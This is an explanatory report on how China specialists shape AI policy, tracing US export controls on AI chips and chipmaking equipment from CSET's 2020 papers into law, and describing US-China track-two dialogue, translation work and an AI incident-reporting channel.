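# China expertise in AI policy: competition with China or cooperation on risk

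## What China specialists do in AI policy, and why the work divides

China specialists in AI policy use their knowledge of China's language, politics, institutions or technology industry to advise on artificial intelligence. Think tanks, universities, AI companies and governments employ them to find out what China is building, what its leaders intend and how other countries should respond. Some of their work is competitive, meaning analysis intended to keep the United States and its allies ahead of China in AI, or to hold China back. Other work is cooperative, meaning analysis, translation or dialogue intended to help China and other countries reduce the risks of AI together. Many of these specialists are safety-motivated analysts, who entered policy mainly to make an AI catastrophe less likely, and some do each kind of work.

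### One plan, two briefs

Two equally skilled analysts might use China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets out the Chinese government's priorities for 2026 to 2030, for different purposes. One might be writing a brief on which chips the United States should stop selling to China. The other might be preparing American officials for talks with Chinese officials about AI incidents, such as a system that its operators can no longer control.

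The chip analyst needs evidence of where US export controls cause shortages in China, how Chinese planners are working around them, and what China still cannot make for itself. Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to limit China's access to advanced AI chips, which supply the processing power (compute) needed to train and run AI models, and to the machines that make such chips. Only a few firms, in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, make those machines.

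Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, found some. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a set of short commentaries from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, she took the plan as a sign that US controls are pushing China to get more out of the chips it already has. Planners want to pool computing capacity nationally, stop local governments from wasting money on ill-considered data centres, and move companies onto large shared cloud services. She also thought the state could do little more to speed up high-end chipmaking, which had become an engineering problem. If she is right, a restriction on a machine that Chinese engineers lack could hold for some time, whatever Beijing spends. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute wrote that Beijing, under outside pressure, is no longer trying only to catch up in one manufacturing process but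 to build up everything around it, including software and data. His reading is less convenient for advocates of controls, and a careful brief has to weigh both. The brief goes to the officials who draw up the control lists, chiefly in the Commerce Department, and to the White House and congressional staff who follow their work.

The incident analyst has a different client and reads different passages. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that a new dialogue with China would create a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Anyone preparing for that dialogue needs to know what the Chinese side is ready to discuss. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter's reading of every mention of AI in the plan, identifies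 a commitment to "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". The wording closely follows remarks that President Xi Jinping made to the Politburo in April 2025, so Chinese officials can probably discuss emergencies without departing from his position. But the planners gave only three concrete examples of risk: data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. An American who opens with loss of human control may find that their Chinese counterpart has no instructions on it.

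The analyst would also collect the names of people whose statements an American delegation would want to have read, such as Miao Wei, a former industry minister. At the same round of annual political meetings, Miao called for an emergency mechanism spanning several departments, with regular drills, and for international cooperation on problems such as cybercrime.

Diplomats and security officials handle official AI talks with China. The National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side at the first meeting, in Geneva in 2024, while China's science, planning, internet and industry agencies supported its delegation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Much of the job is knowing who will come and what they want. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the Americans brought technical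 experts to Geneva to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted Washington to lift export controls.

Other cooperative work contributes to track-two dialogue, unofficial talks between experts from different countries, who often report back to their governments. "Track 1.5" talks include both officials and outside experts. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one such meeting in Beijing in August 2026, where Chinese agencies and think tanks met American participants, including the Asia Society.

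The plan says China should explore pathways towards 通用人工智能, and both analysts have to decide how to translate the phrase. AI Safety in China points out that it can mean "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, usually a system about as capable as a person across most tasks) or merely "general artificial intelligence". Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose" AI. Using "AGI" in the chip brief would make China appear to have adopted the American laboratories' goal, while "general-purpose AI" would make the line read like ordinary industrial policy. In the incident brief, "AGI" could lead negotiators to assume that the two sides share a vocabulary when they do not.

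### Why people who fear an AI catastrophe study China

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, whether from misuse of AI, loss of control over AI systems, or a war that AI helps to cause. The case for studying Chinese policy documents because of this risk rests mainly on two arguments.

One argument for cooperation is that the danger is shared and no country can remove it alone. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers in what it considers the most pressing global problems, describes safety from advanced AI as a global public good in its review *China-related AI safety and governance*. A country that slows down to make its systems safer bears all the drawbacks, including slower progress at home, while every country benefits. Countries therefore tend to do too little, though they have sometimes done better, and the review cites the protection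 of the ozone layer as an example.

The other argument is that governments and companies competing to be first may skimp on safety, and each then has to fear that the others are skimping too. Sihao Huang, then working on semiconductor policy at the research organisation RAND, compared this to a prisoner's dilemma in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. Suppose each country can either rush or wait until it has tested its systems. Rushing gains an advantage if the other side waits and avoids falling behind if it doesn't, so both rush, although both would prefer that neither did. Huang's example was a weapon that sometimes kills its own users but reacts in a tenth of a second, where a human takes minutes. Once one army fields it, the other may feel compelled to follow.

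It is unclear how well the model fits. The 80,000 Hours review acknowledges in its notes that a latecomer can benefit from the front-runner's research, and that regulation and legal liability can keep rivals from cutting corners in industries such as pharmaceuticals. Huang himself thought the average Google DeepMind engineer was probably thinking about competing with Anthropic and OpenAI, not Baidu or Alibaba. If so, some of the pressure to hurry comes from competition among American and British companies, and no policy toward China will remove it. Race framing, which describes AI development as a contest that either the United States or China will win, leaves out this competition among companies.

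Huang saw three ways to escape the dilemma, to the extent that it is real. One country can get so far ahead that there is effectively no race, and he credited export controls with having opened such a gap. The two countries can coordinate by linking AI to other issues they bargain over and finding ways to check each other's promises. Or the likely winner can convince the loser that losing will not be so bad, for example by committing in advance to share the benefits. He wanted the United States to pursue all three together.

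According to a summary of her views by AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai observes that the harder each side seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt common guardrails. China specialists divide over this point, and they disagree about cause and effect more than about values. Two people who share the same fear of catastrophe and the same reading of Chinese politics can still make opposite recommendations, depending on what they think a lead does. A lead is the time by which one country's best AI systems are ahead of another's. Competitive work is a form of safety work if a long lead lets the country in front slow down and take care, but it adds to the danger it was supposed to reduce if the pursuit of a lead makes both sides hurry.

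### How the career advice presents the choice

80,000 Hours described possible jobs for people who wanted to act on that fear. The organisation helped to start effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and its advice influenced readers from that movement. In 2018 it published *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a guide it has since edited, and added "China specialists" to its list of priority careers. It reasoned that China would be central to AI, pandemics and nuclear security, that few people in the movement knew much about the country, and that organisations working on these risks struggled to find anyone who did. It roughly guessed that at least ten people with good knowledge of China would be useful within a few years, about four of them on AI. Good knowledge meant at least three years of study or of living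 in China.

The guide's aim was coordination, as its title suggests. It did mention working in governments that set policy between China and the West, and noted that foreign policy often centres on the national interest, whereas its readers should try to help all people equally. It did not say what such a reader should do in an office whose job is to serve the national interest.

The current 80,000 Hours review is narrower in subject and more cautious. It is based on what the organisation calls a shallow investigation, and it rates the path "sometimes recommended", depending on personal fit. It covers safety research at Chinese companies and universities, governance research, the study of cooperation as a technical problem, translation, and advisory posts inside AI companies. It also lists the job of China AI analyst at a leading American or British think tank, such as the Center for Security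 and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University or the Center for a New American Security. These analysts research AI developments in China, make recommendations to policymakers, talk to the press and sometimes take part in track-two dialogue. The review does not specify whether their recommendations would concern chip policy or talks with China. 80,000 Hours says it has not investigated China-focused roles inside the American and other Western governments, though it thinks they could be impactful.

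So the review says least about the jobs where people make competitive policy. It does warn that national-security think tanks may face more pressure to serve policymakers' wish for strategic advantage than research groups with a long-term focus, which it suggests leave more room to look for disinterested forms of coordination. It also advises readers to resist the influence of colleagues who have little empathy for people in the other country.

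Practical obstacles also divide specialists between the two kinds of work. Helen Toner of CSET has suggested that long stays in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make an American security clearance harder to obtain. The same experiences prepare someone for cooperative work. The effect is uncertain, and there are exceptions, such as Matthew Pottinger, who spent seven years as a reporter in Beijing and later became US deputy national security adviser. Still, a young specialist who wants to keep the option of a government job has a reason to spend less time in China.

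In its most recent estimate, for 2021, 80,000 Hours put the number of people worldwide working full-time on coordination between China and the West on AI safety and governance at only around 100. That figure is a guess, extrapolated in part from three of the sixty staff at two organisations, and it is now old.

### The middle of the range

China specialists' work on AI policy ranges from competitive to cooperative. Some recommend which machines to add to an export control list, while others draft procedures for two governments to exchange reports of AI accidents. Much of their work lies in between, including assessments of how good Chinese models are, how many chips Chinese companies have, and what holds them back.

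Huang made an assessment of this sort in his mid-2024 interview. He put China's best language models roughly one and a half to two years behind the American frontier and said compute was a very big part of the reason. The estimate is now out of date, but an advocate of export controls could have cited it as evidence that chips were the right target. Someone preparing talks could have used it to judge how soon Chinese companies would have systems dangerous enough to need an incident procedure, and which companies those would be. Both could also use the English translations of Chinese AI documents that CSET and DigiChina publish, since translators can't control who reads their work.

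Even cooperative work can have competitive uses. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported that former American officials who favoured renewed safety talks argued that the talks would show Washington where China was advancing and where it was vulnerable. This argument may help persuade a sceptical administration to support dialogue, but it may also give Chinese participants a reason to say less.

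Because the work falls along a continuous range, a job title is poor evidence of what a person believes. A hawkish specialist favours pressure on China and sees its progress in AI mainly as a threat. Studying chip supply does not make someone a hawk, and hawks can also take part in track-two dialogue. To find out whether safety-motivated analysts moved toward competitive work over the years, one therefore has to look at what they wrote, recommended and were willing to sign, and at where they went to work.

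Whether competitive work raises or lowers catastrophic risk is a separate question from whether analysts have become more hawkish. They could have become more hawkish because the evidence supported that view, and they could have done harm without changing their minds. The effect on risk depends on whether export controls lengthen the American lead and whether anyone uses the extra time for safety. It also depends on whether the controls give Washington something it can offer or withhold to obtain an agreement, or instead convince Beijing that no agreement is worth having.

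## How analysts' proposals became export controls

The export controls that the United States imposed on October 7, 2022 are a well-documented case of analysts' proposals for competing with China becoming law. Several of the officials who designed the controls had published parts of the plan in 2020, while working at a research centre founded with a grant from a funder worried about an AI catastrophe.

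That centre was CSET at Georgetown University. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy (2019) recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch it, and filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grant-maker close to the effective altruism movement. In its announcement, *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence, Policy Comes to Georgetown*, Georgetown University wrote about national security and promised nonpartisan analysis for policymakers. Jason Matheny, the founding director, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. According to the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy later added more than $50 million, and the centre had over 50 full-time staff by July 2022.

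On January 10, 2019, seven weeks before its public launch, CSET (2019) wrote to the Commerce Department, which was reviewing export controls on emerging technologies, about the security risks that would follow if democracies lost their lead in AI.

### What the 2020 papers proposed

The Commerce Department had to decide which AI technologies it could usefully control. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020), a CSET brief, considered software, algorithms, datasets, chips and chipmaking equipment, and found that only the equipment was a promising target for new rules. Companies give away general-purpose AI software, so officials could hardly stop it from spreading, and trying to do so would hurt American firms and deter foreign researchers. Existing rules covered the more specialized software and data that militaries use.

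By contrast, American, Japanese and Dutch firms made about 94 per cent of chipmaking equipment. The most advanced photolithography machines, which use light to print a chip's pattern onto silicon, cost $116 million each, and only one company built them, a few dozen a year. Flynn thought such machines would be very hard to copy, steal or smuggle.

Flynn opposed broad controls on the chips themselves for the time being, arguing that governments should restrict equipment before they consider restricting chips. He accepted restrictions on military buyers but argued that a wider ban would create a market for Chinese chipmakers. His example was Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When American controls kept Intel's processors out of it, Chinese engineers used a locally designed processor. Less than a year and a half later, the machine was the fastest in the world, and the Chinese processor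 industry had earned hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel had lost. The example is weak evidence about commercial AI because it is a single case and the builders of a national supercomputer don't have to turn a profit.

The order matters because the two restrictions lead Chinese buyers to different suppliers. Suppose a cloud company in Hangzhou needs ten thousand AI chips. If Washington restricts only equipment, the company can buy from Nvidia, the dominant American supplier, and a Chinese chipmaker gets neither modern machines nor that customer's money. If Washington restricts only chips, the company must order from a Chinese supplier, and the income helps that supplier buy foreign machines and improve. An equipment ban works slowly because machines already in China can run for years, whereas a chip ban takes effect with the next shipment. But restricting only equipment preserves leverage,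 since Washington can still threaten to stop chip sales.

Flynn thanked Matheny, Saif Khan and Helen Toner, among others, for their input. Two months later, in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands apply a presumption of denial, meaning that officials refuse an export licence unless there is a good reason to grant it. Their first priority was photolithography equipment that could make transistors of 45 nanometres or smaller, a size chipmakers first mass-produced in 2007. They estimated that as the machines already in China wore out, the country's share of world chipmaking capacity, weighted for quality, would fall from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

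Khan and Flynn, however, wanted democracies to keep selling China the chips for "peaceful commercial purposes", but not to the army or the surveillance apparatus. They feared that Chinese factories would otherwise meet the demand. They wanted China to depend on imported chips so that democracies could choose which Chinese users got advanced ones and could influence Beijing's conduct.

In February 2020, the same month as Flynn's brief, CSET also published *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), which Tarun Chhabra co-wrote with four others. The paper proposed ten initiatives for allied cooperation on AI, including one headed "Exploit hardware chokepoints". Under that initiative, the United States would approach the Netherlands and Japan about photolithography, and Japan about the machines that deposit and etch layers of material on a chip. It would then agree with Taiwan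 and South Korea on the terms on which all three would sell leading chips to China.

In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* (Foreign Affairs, summer 2020), Ben Buchanan complained that policymakers paid attention to data and algorithms but took compute for granted. Training an AI system requires trillions or quadrillions of calculations, he argued, so whoever controls the fastest processors has "a powerful point of leverage between nations".

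These papers mostly give familiar national-security reasons: advanced weapons, surveillance, human rights and the democracies' lead. Neither of Flynn's papers mentions loss of control over AI. Imbrie and colleagues came closer to the funder's concern when they warned that rivals might rush military AI into use without adequate testing. So did Khan in CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (January 2021), when he argued that democracies in control of advanced chips could see that AI and other technologies "are developed and deployed safely and ethically". A brief for the Commerce Department has to make a national-security case, so the omission of catastrophe is weak evidence of what the authors privately feared. But because of that omission, officials could adopt the proposals without sharing those fears.

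The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to study how AI could strengthen American security, gave similar advice slightly earlier. Abdelhady (2020), in *National Security Commission on AI Recommends Export Controls on Semiconductor Hardware*, described its call for equipment controls in January 2020, a month before Flynn's paper. The two bodies were not independent, since Matheny was a member of the commission. Its final report, in March 2021, urged a presumption of denial for exports of advanced chipmaking tools, in coordination with the Dutch and Japanese. It also asked the government to adopt as formal policy a long-standing practice of keeping China's chip industry two generations behind, according to The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. In its plan for carrying this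 out, NSCAI's *Technology Protection* (2021), the commission added the condition that controls should not replace investment and innovation at home.

### How the authors became officials

By the time the commission reported, staff from the commission and CSET were moving into government. Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan and Matheny all joined the Biden administration in 2021, as did Chris McGuire, the commission's former director of research. The fullest press account of their work there is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told its reporters that CSET and the commission had been the two most influential institutions outside government on the subject.

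Matheny oversaw technology policy from a post shared between the White House science office and the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign-policy staff. Chhabra became the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and several former officials described him as a key architect of the export controls. Their superiors had asked the group to start work on chipmaking equipment during the transition before Biden took office.

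Chivvis (2026), in a history of Biden's China strategy for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the heads of the national-security agencies approved an internal strategy paper in summer 2021 and that a first version of the controls was ready by the end of that year. Agencies then argued for months. The NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department wanted strong restrictions, while the Treasury, the trade representative's office and the Commerce Department were more cautious. Treasury officials said that China would catch up anyway, that a cut-off would spur it to build its own chip industry, and that Washington would have more bargaining power if Chinese AI kept running on American technology.

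This was close to what Flynn and Khan had written about chips in 2020. By now the former CSET analysts wanted to restrict chips as well as equipment. Buchanan's account of those years, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, suggests why. In 2020 a team including future founders of Anthropic published "scaling laws", equations that relate an AI model's performance to the compute used to train it. In May of that year, after both of Flynn's papers had come out, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that showed how capable a model trained with a large amount of compute could be. Chivvis writes that the NSC team assumed AI capabilities would rise exponentially with compute, so a small restriction early on would have a large effect later. On that assumption, waiting for old machines to wear out would have looked far too slow.

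Flynn had objected to restricting chips without first restricting equipment, and the new plan restricted both. The change of plan therefore does not show that the analysts had become more hawkish.

Biden sided with the NSC. He told his staff to keep the controls narrow, using phrases such as "use a scalpel", though his instruction on technological competition with China in general was "Go for the jugular". Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted the rules in place before Chinese companies could buy it. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with military exercises around the island. One official told Chivvis that this "enabled us to pull the trigger". On August 26 the administration privately informed Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H100 or its predecessor,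 the A100.

On September 16, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". This went beyond the commission's advice because officials believed that a fixed gap between generations of chips would not guarantee any gap in AI. A buyer can match the power of a few new chips by linking many older ones together, though this takes more money and electricity. Officials assumed that China would find a way to do it.

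### What the rule banned, and how it reached other countries

The October rule required a licence to send China chips above set performance levels, with a presumption of denial. It also covered supercomputers and the equipment for making advanced chips. The rule was harsher on chips than the 2020 papers had proposed. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) noted that the chip ban applied to any buyer in China, even one with a harmless commercial use. The rule was milder than the papers on equipment, because it was aimed at factories making processors at about 16 nanometres or smaller, whereas Khan and Flynn had wanted to start at 45.

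Officials used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign companies from filling the gap. The rule extends American export law to goods made anywhere in the world with American technology, software or equipment. The first Trump administration had learned why it was needed when it restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design firm. In 2019 it barred companies from selling American technology to Huawei without a licence, but suppliers argued that goods shipped from other countries were not American exports, and much of the trade continued. In 2020 the administration applied the rule to Huawei. That stopped TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, from supplying Huawei, even though the chips never entered the United States.

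Biden's team applied the same principle to advanced AI chips for the whole of China. Their preparations also led to controls on Russia. At a Christmas party in 2021, as Russian troops massed on the Ukrainian border, Sullivan asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. It did so immediately after the invasion in February 2022.

The administration chose diplomacy for chipmaking equipment. The Dutch and Japanese governments were not eager to restrict their own companies, which include ASML, the Dutch maker of the best photolithography machines, and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The United States went ahead alone in October 2022. Alan Estevez, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, called this "a down payment" that showed the allies the United States would accept losses too. Talks then sped up. Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts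 separately in January 2023, and by the end of the month both countries had agreed to follow. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that his government could accept the lost profits but not a conflict with the United States.

The allies' rules stayed looser than the American ones, including those on servicing machines already in China. Buchanan has since said that a more aggressive option was to apply the foreign direct product rule to equipment too, and that he would have liked to do more, faster. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, said that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the controls began. If so, in the first years of the policy Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips but could still buy many of the machines for making their own, which is close to the situation Flynn had warned against.

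### Why officials wanted it

The government justified the rule on military and human-rights grounds. *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability*, a legal journal's note on the rule, quotes passages on faster and more accurate military decisions, the design of nuclear and other weapons, and the surveillance of citizens. Estevez gave a similar reason in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, saying that AI was going to drive future military operations.

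Officials told Chivvis that restrictions were essential to winning a race to artificial general intelligence and the power it would bring over economies, politics and war. The Pentagon's more immediate worry was that the Chinese military was catching up. Buchanan denies that the policy depends on any forecast of general AI. He says the team defended the controls by citing nuclear weapons and code-breaking before very powerful AI systems, and that the first two were reason enough. Dean Ball, who helped to write the second Trump administration's AI plan, dismisses the military argument as "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thinks the Chinese army will get whatever AI it needs, and that the controls are really about economic competition.

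An official could support the rule for any one of these reasons, which probably helped it get through so many agencies. But the reasons justify different rules. If the danger were chiefly weapons laboratories, controls on particular buyers might prevent much of it, provided officials could tell who ended up with the chips. A ban on sales to everyone in China, which officials planned to update every year, makes most sense if the total compute available to a country will determine how advanced its AI becomes. The scope of the October rule is therefore some evidence that the belief about general AI mattered. Recollections are weaker evidence, because most of these interviews took place after ChatGPT's release, when it reflected well on people to have held that belief early. But Buchanan's 2020 article shows that he considered compute decisive before he took office.

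### Tightening, then bargaining

Nvidia found a way around the first rule within months. The 2022 thresholds depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so the company slowed that connection in two models for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800, and left most of their processing power intact. On October 17, 2023, the Commerce Department introduced new measures of total performance and of performance relative to a chip's size, which brought the A800, the H800 and some gaming chips under the controls. The new rule also covered overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. The Commerce Department had proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, but the White House and three other agencies refused.

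The administration added more rules in its last months. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and extended the foreign direct product rule to advanced chipmaking equipment made anywhere, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. After reports that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei, the administration tightened the checks on chip factories. On January 13, 2025 it issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system meant to stop China from obtaining chips through third countries. Allen, in CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), called it the administration's biggest step on AI and geopolitics since October 2022. Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the rule, said that selling more American chips abroad would mean more of them reaching China, but that Chinese companies might fill any market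 Washington closed.

The second Trump administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025, before most of it had taken effect. In April it had banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits, but it reversed the ban some months later after intensive lobbying by Nvidia (CSET 2025). In August it agreed to let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell such chips to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, an arrangement that Fortune (2025) said turned export controls into something like a bargaining tool. That summer the administration also lifted a ban on chip-design software, imposed in May, after Beijing agreed to resume some sales of rare earth minerals.

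Nvidia then hoped to sell China a reduced version of its next generation of chips. Khan, who had left government by then, said that unlimited sales of such chips would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy", because Chinese companies could just buy more of them. In December 2025 Trump approved export licences for the H200, an improved version of the H100, the chip that the original controls had been timed to keep out of China.

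Former Biden officials objected at once. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) replied that their objections depended on superintelligence being near, and that AI progress seemed to have levelled off. Progress in 2026 has made the second claim out of date. The first is harder to dismiss, and it is in tension with Buchanan's view that the controls make sense whatever one expects of AI. A few thousand H200s may matter a good deal if the worry is nuclear simulation, but the total number sold matters far more if the worry is a race for general AI.

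By contrast, the administration has tightened controls on chipmaking equipment. On August 29, 2025, the same month as the revenue deal, it announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to send chipmaking tools to their own factories in China, and it placed a similar restriction on TSMC. Its AI plan also proposed new controls on the components of these tools. Enforcement is weaker than the rules suggest. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP on toolmakers' sales to China, found that Chinese companies got around blacklists by obscuring which firm was really buying.

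At the end of 2026, the United States still has the basic system of export controls it created in October 2022. The controls on chipmaking equipment have become stricter, but the president can allow chip exports by granting licences. Members of Congress have tried to limit his discretion. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists several of their bills, including the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way of confirming their location. The Remote Access Security Act addresses a gap that CNAS pointed out in 2023, when Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips through the cloud that they could not buy.

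The administration has applied the same legal powers to AI models, which Flynn had considered a poor target for export controls, except for narrow military uses. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to its models, including access by foreign nationals inside the United States. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the department was not enforcing the model controls it had inherited from the Biden administration.

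### How much the analysts mattered

The first argument against giving the analysts much credit is timing. The first Trump administration restricted Huawei in 2019 and extended the restriction abroad in 2020. It also blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China. Khan and Flynn welcomed the Dutch refusal of an ASML licence as a start on their approach, so at least part of the equipment policy was under way before they published. The commission had also recommended equipment controls, and before any of the CSET alumni held office, Biden's transition team wanted work on them to begin.

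Both parties in Congress also welcomed the 2022 rule, and Republicans asked for more. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) accused export-control officials of fuelling China's technological rise for two decades in pursuit of short-term gains. Given this pressure, some further action against Chinese chipmaking was likely regardless of who staffed the NSC.

The Trump administration's policy had been different. Bown (2021), in *The Missing Chips*, described its handling of a complex supply chain as clumsy, and Nordin (2023) contrasted its erratic pursuit of individual Chinese companies with Biden's restrictions on the whole supply chain. Moving from a list of companies to a limit on a country's compute required someone in government to believe that compute would decide the course of AI, and to know which machines and thresholds to name. In 2021 few officials did. The Treasury and Commerce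 Departments resisted, and Nvidia lobbied hard. ChatGPT did not come out until November 30, 2022, almost eight weeks after the rule.

Most of the evidence for the analysts' influence comes from the analysts and their colleagues, who have reason to remember their own role as central. Sullivan's support was indispensable, and Biden made the final decision. But Chivvis and The Wire China agree on who did the work, and Treasury officials who lost the argument also describe a dispute over how far to go. The analysts appear to have done much to determine how broad the controls were and how early they came, though some kind of equipment control would probably have come without them.

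Events since 2025 are consistent with that reading. The second Trump administration closed the NSC's technology directorate, and the Commerce bureau that writes the rules lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export-control policy and licences. Within months, chip sales to China became negotiable, while the equipment rules, which had wider support from the start, stayed in place and in some areas grew stricter. The comparison is imperfect because the new president also wanted trade deals and listened to Nvidia's chief executive. But the chip ban is the part of the policy that has weakened since the analysts left, and in their 2020 papers they had advised against banning chips until equipment controls were in place.

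## How specialists work on shared risks with China

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This is the most definite result of cooperative work so far, though it is less definite than the October 2022 chip rule. The work behind such an agreement usually begins when someone translates and explains what the other country is doing. Experts then meet unofficially, some of them sign a shared statement, officials hold talks, and the two governments may finally adopt a procedure that their staff can follow. The steps often overlap or come out of order, and most efforts stall.

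Both governments and the groups that arrange such talks tend to describe any meeting as progress. Four levels of result help to separate the claims:

- **Contact made:** people from both countries met and could meet again.
- **Words agreed:** both sides accepted the same text.
- **Procedure working:** someone used an arrangement, at least in a drill, and the other side responded as promised.
- **Behaviour changed:** a government, army or company did something it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying the release of a model.

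Only a change in behaviour directly lowers catastrophic risk. A working procedure for responding to early warnings comes close, because a warning does little good unless someone acts on it.

### Translation and analysis

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, is an intermediary between Chinese and foreign groups. It publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, it published *State of AI Safety in China*, an English-language survey of Chinese research, regulation and expert opinion. Foreign officials who had assumed that nobody in China worked on AI risks could use the survey to find the people who did.

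Concordia also brings ideas into China. In July 2025 it published a risk management framework for advanced AI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The framework sets "yellow lines", which are early warning signs, and "red lines", which a developer should never let a model cross. The laboratory then tested Chinese and foreign models against these thresholds and reported that some had crossed a yellow line but none had crossed a red one. Running such tests, which Western companies had already made familiar, was a small change in behaviour for a leading Chinese laboratory. It might have run them without Concordia, though, and there is no sign that the results delayed the release of any model.

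Knowing Chinese matters most when a translator has had to choose between meanings and English readers can't see the choice. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". When Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, he called for coordination against the "security risks" of AI, according to the English version of a report from the state news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). An American reader might think of hackers and spies, but the original could equally cover a system that fails by accident.

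Xi added that AI must always remain under human control. China's science ministry had published ethical norms with almost the same words in September 2021, so a specialist who knew this would not credit the summit with a new Chinese position, even though the statement sounds like a concession to people who worry about catastrophe. Because the phrase is already familiar to the Chinese side, an American negotiator can use it without asking them to accept anything new.

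The usual weakness of this sort of analysis is selective coverage. Someone who reads only a newsletter about AI safety in China may overestimate how much safety matters in Beijing. Concordia also needs to stay on workable terms with Chinese officials, so its silence on a subject is weak evidence that there is nothing to report.

### Unofficial dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a track-two dialogue on AI in national security since 2019. The head of the American delegation said at an event that they had held eleven rounds by January 2025, meeting in third countries and, during the pandemic, by video (Brookings 2025). The teams stayed largely the same across two American administrations.

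Participants found early on that they lacked common definitions, which made it hard to know what the other side's answers meant. Their meetings, held over several years, therefore produced a glossary of AI terms. For example, a promise to keep a human "involved" in the use of a weapon might mean that an officer approves each strike, that an officer approves the mission and the software picks the targets, or only that someone can switch the system off. Without a shared definition, two governments could sign the promise, build quite different weapons and each believe that the other had cheated.

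On the scale above, the dialogue has established contact and agreed on some wording. Its participants know the criticism that it is only talk. Tsinghua CISS's podcast on the restart of official talks included a segment on the question "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?", with guests who included the head of AI governance research at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. It also covered the dangers of putting AI into early-warning and command systems, where a false alarm could start a war before anyone has checked it.

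One answer to the complaint is that the unofficial talks continued when the official ones stopped. The US and Chinese governments held no direct talks on AI safety for about two years after May 2024, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. When they were ready to resume, each could call on people who had been arguing with their counterparts for years.

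The link between these experts and their governments is the weak point. David Edelman, who has taken part on the American side, said in Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* that the process rests on mutual interest because the two governments do not trust each other. He named the political relationship as a core difficulty, since it can change regardless of what the experts do. A dispute over Taiwan can make a definition useless the same day a delegation settles it. A delegation also needs someone in government to report to, and an American participant would have looked to offices such as the NSC's technology directorate, which has since closed.

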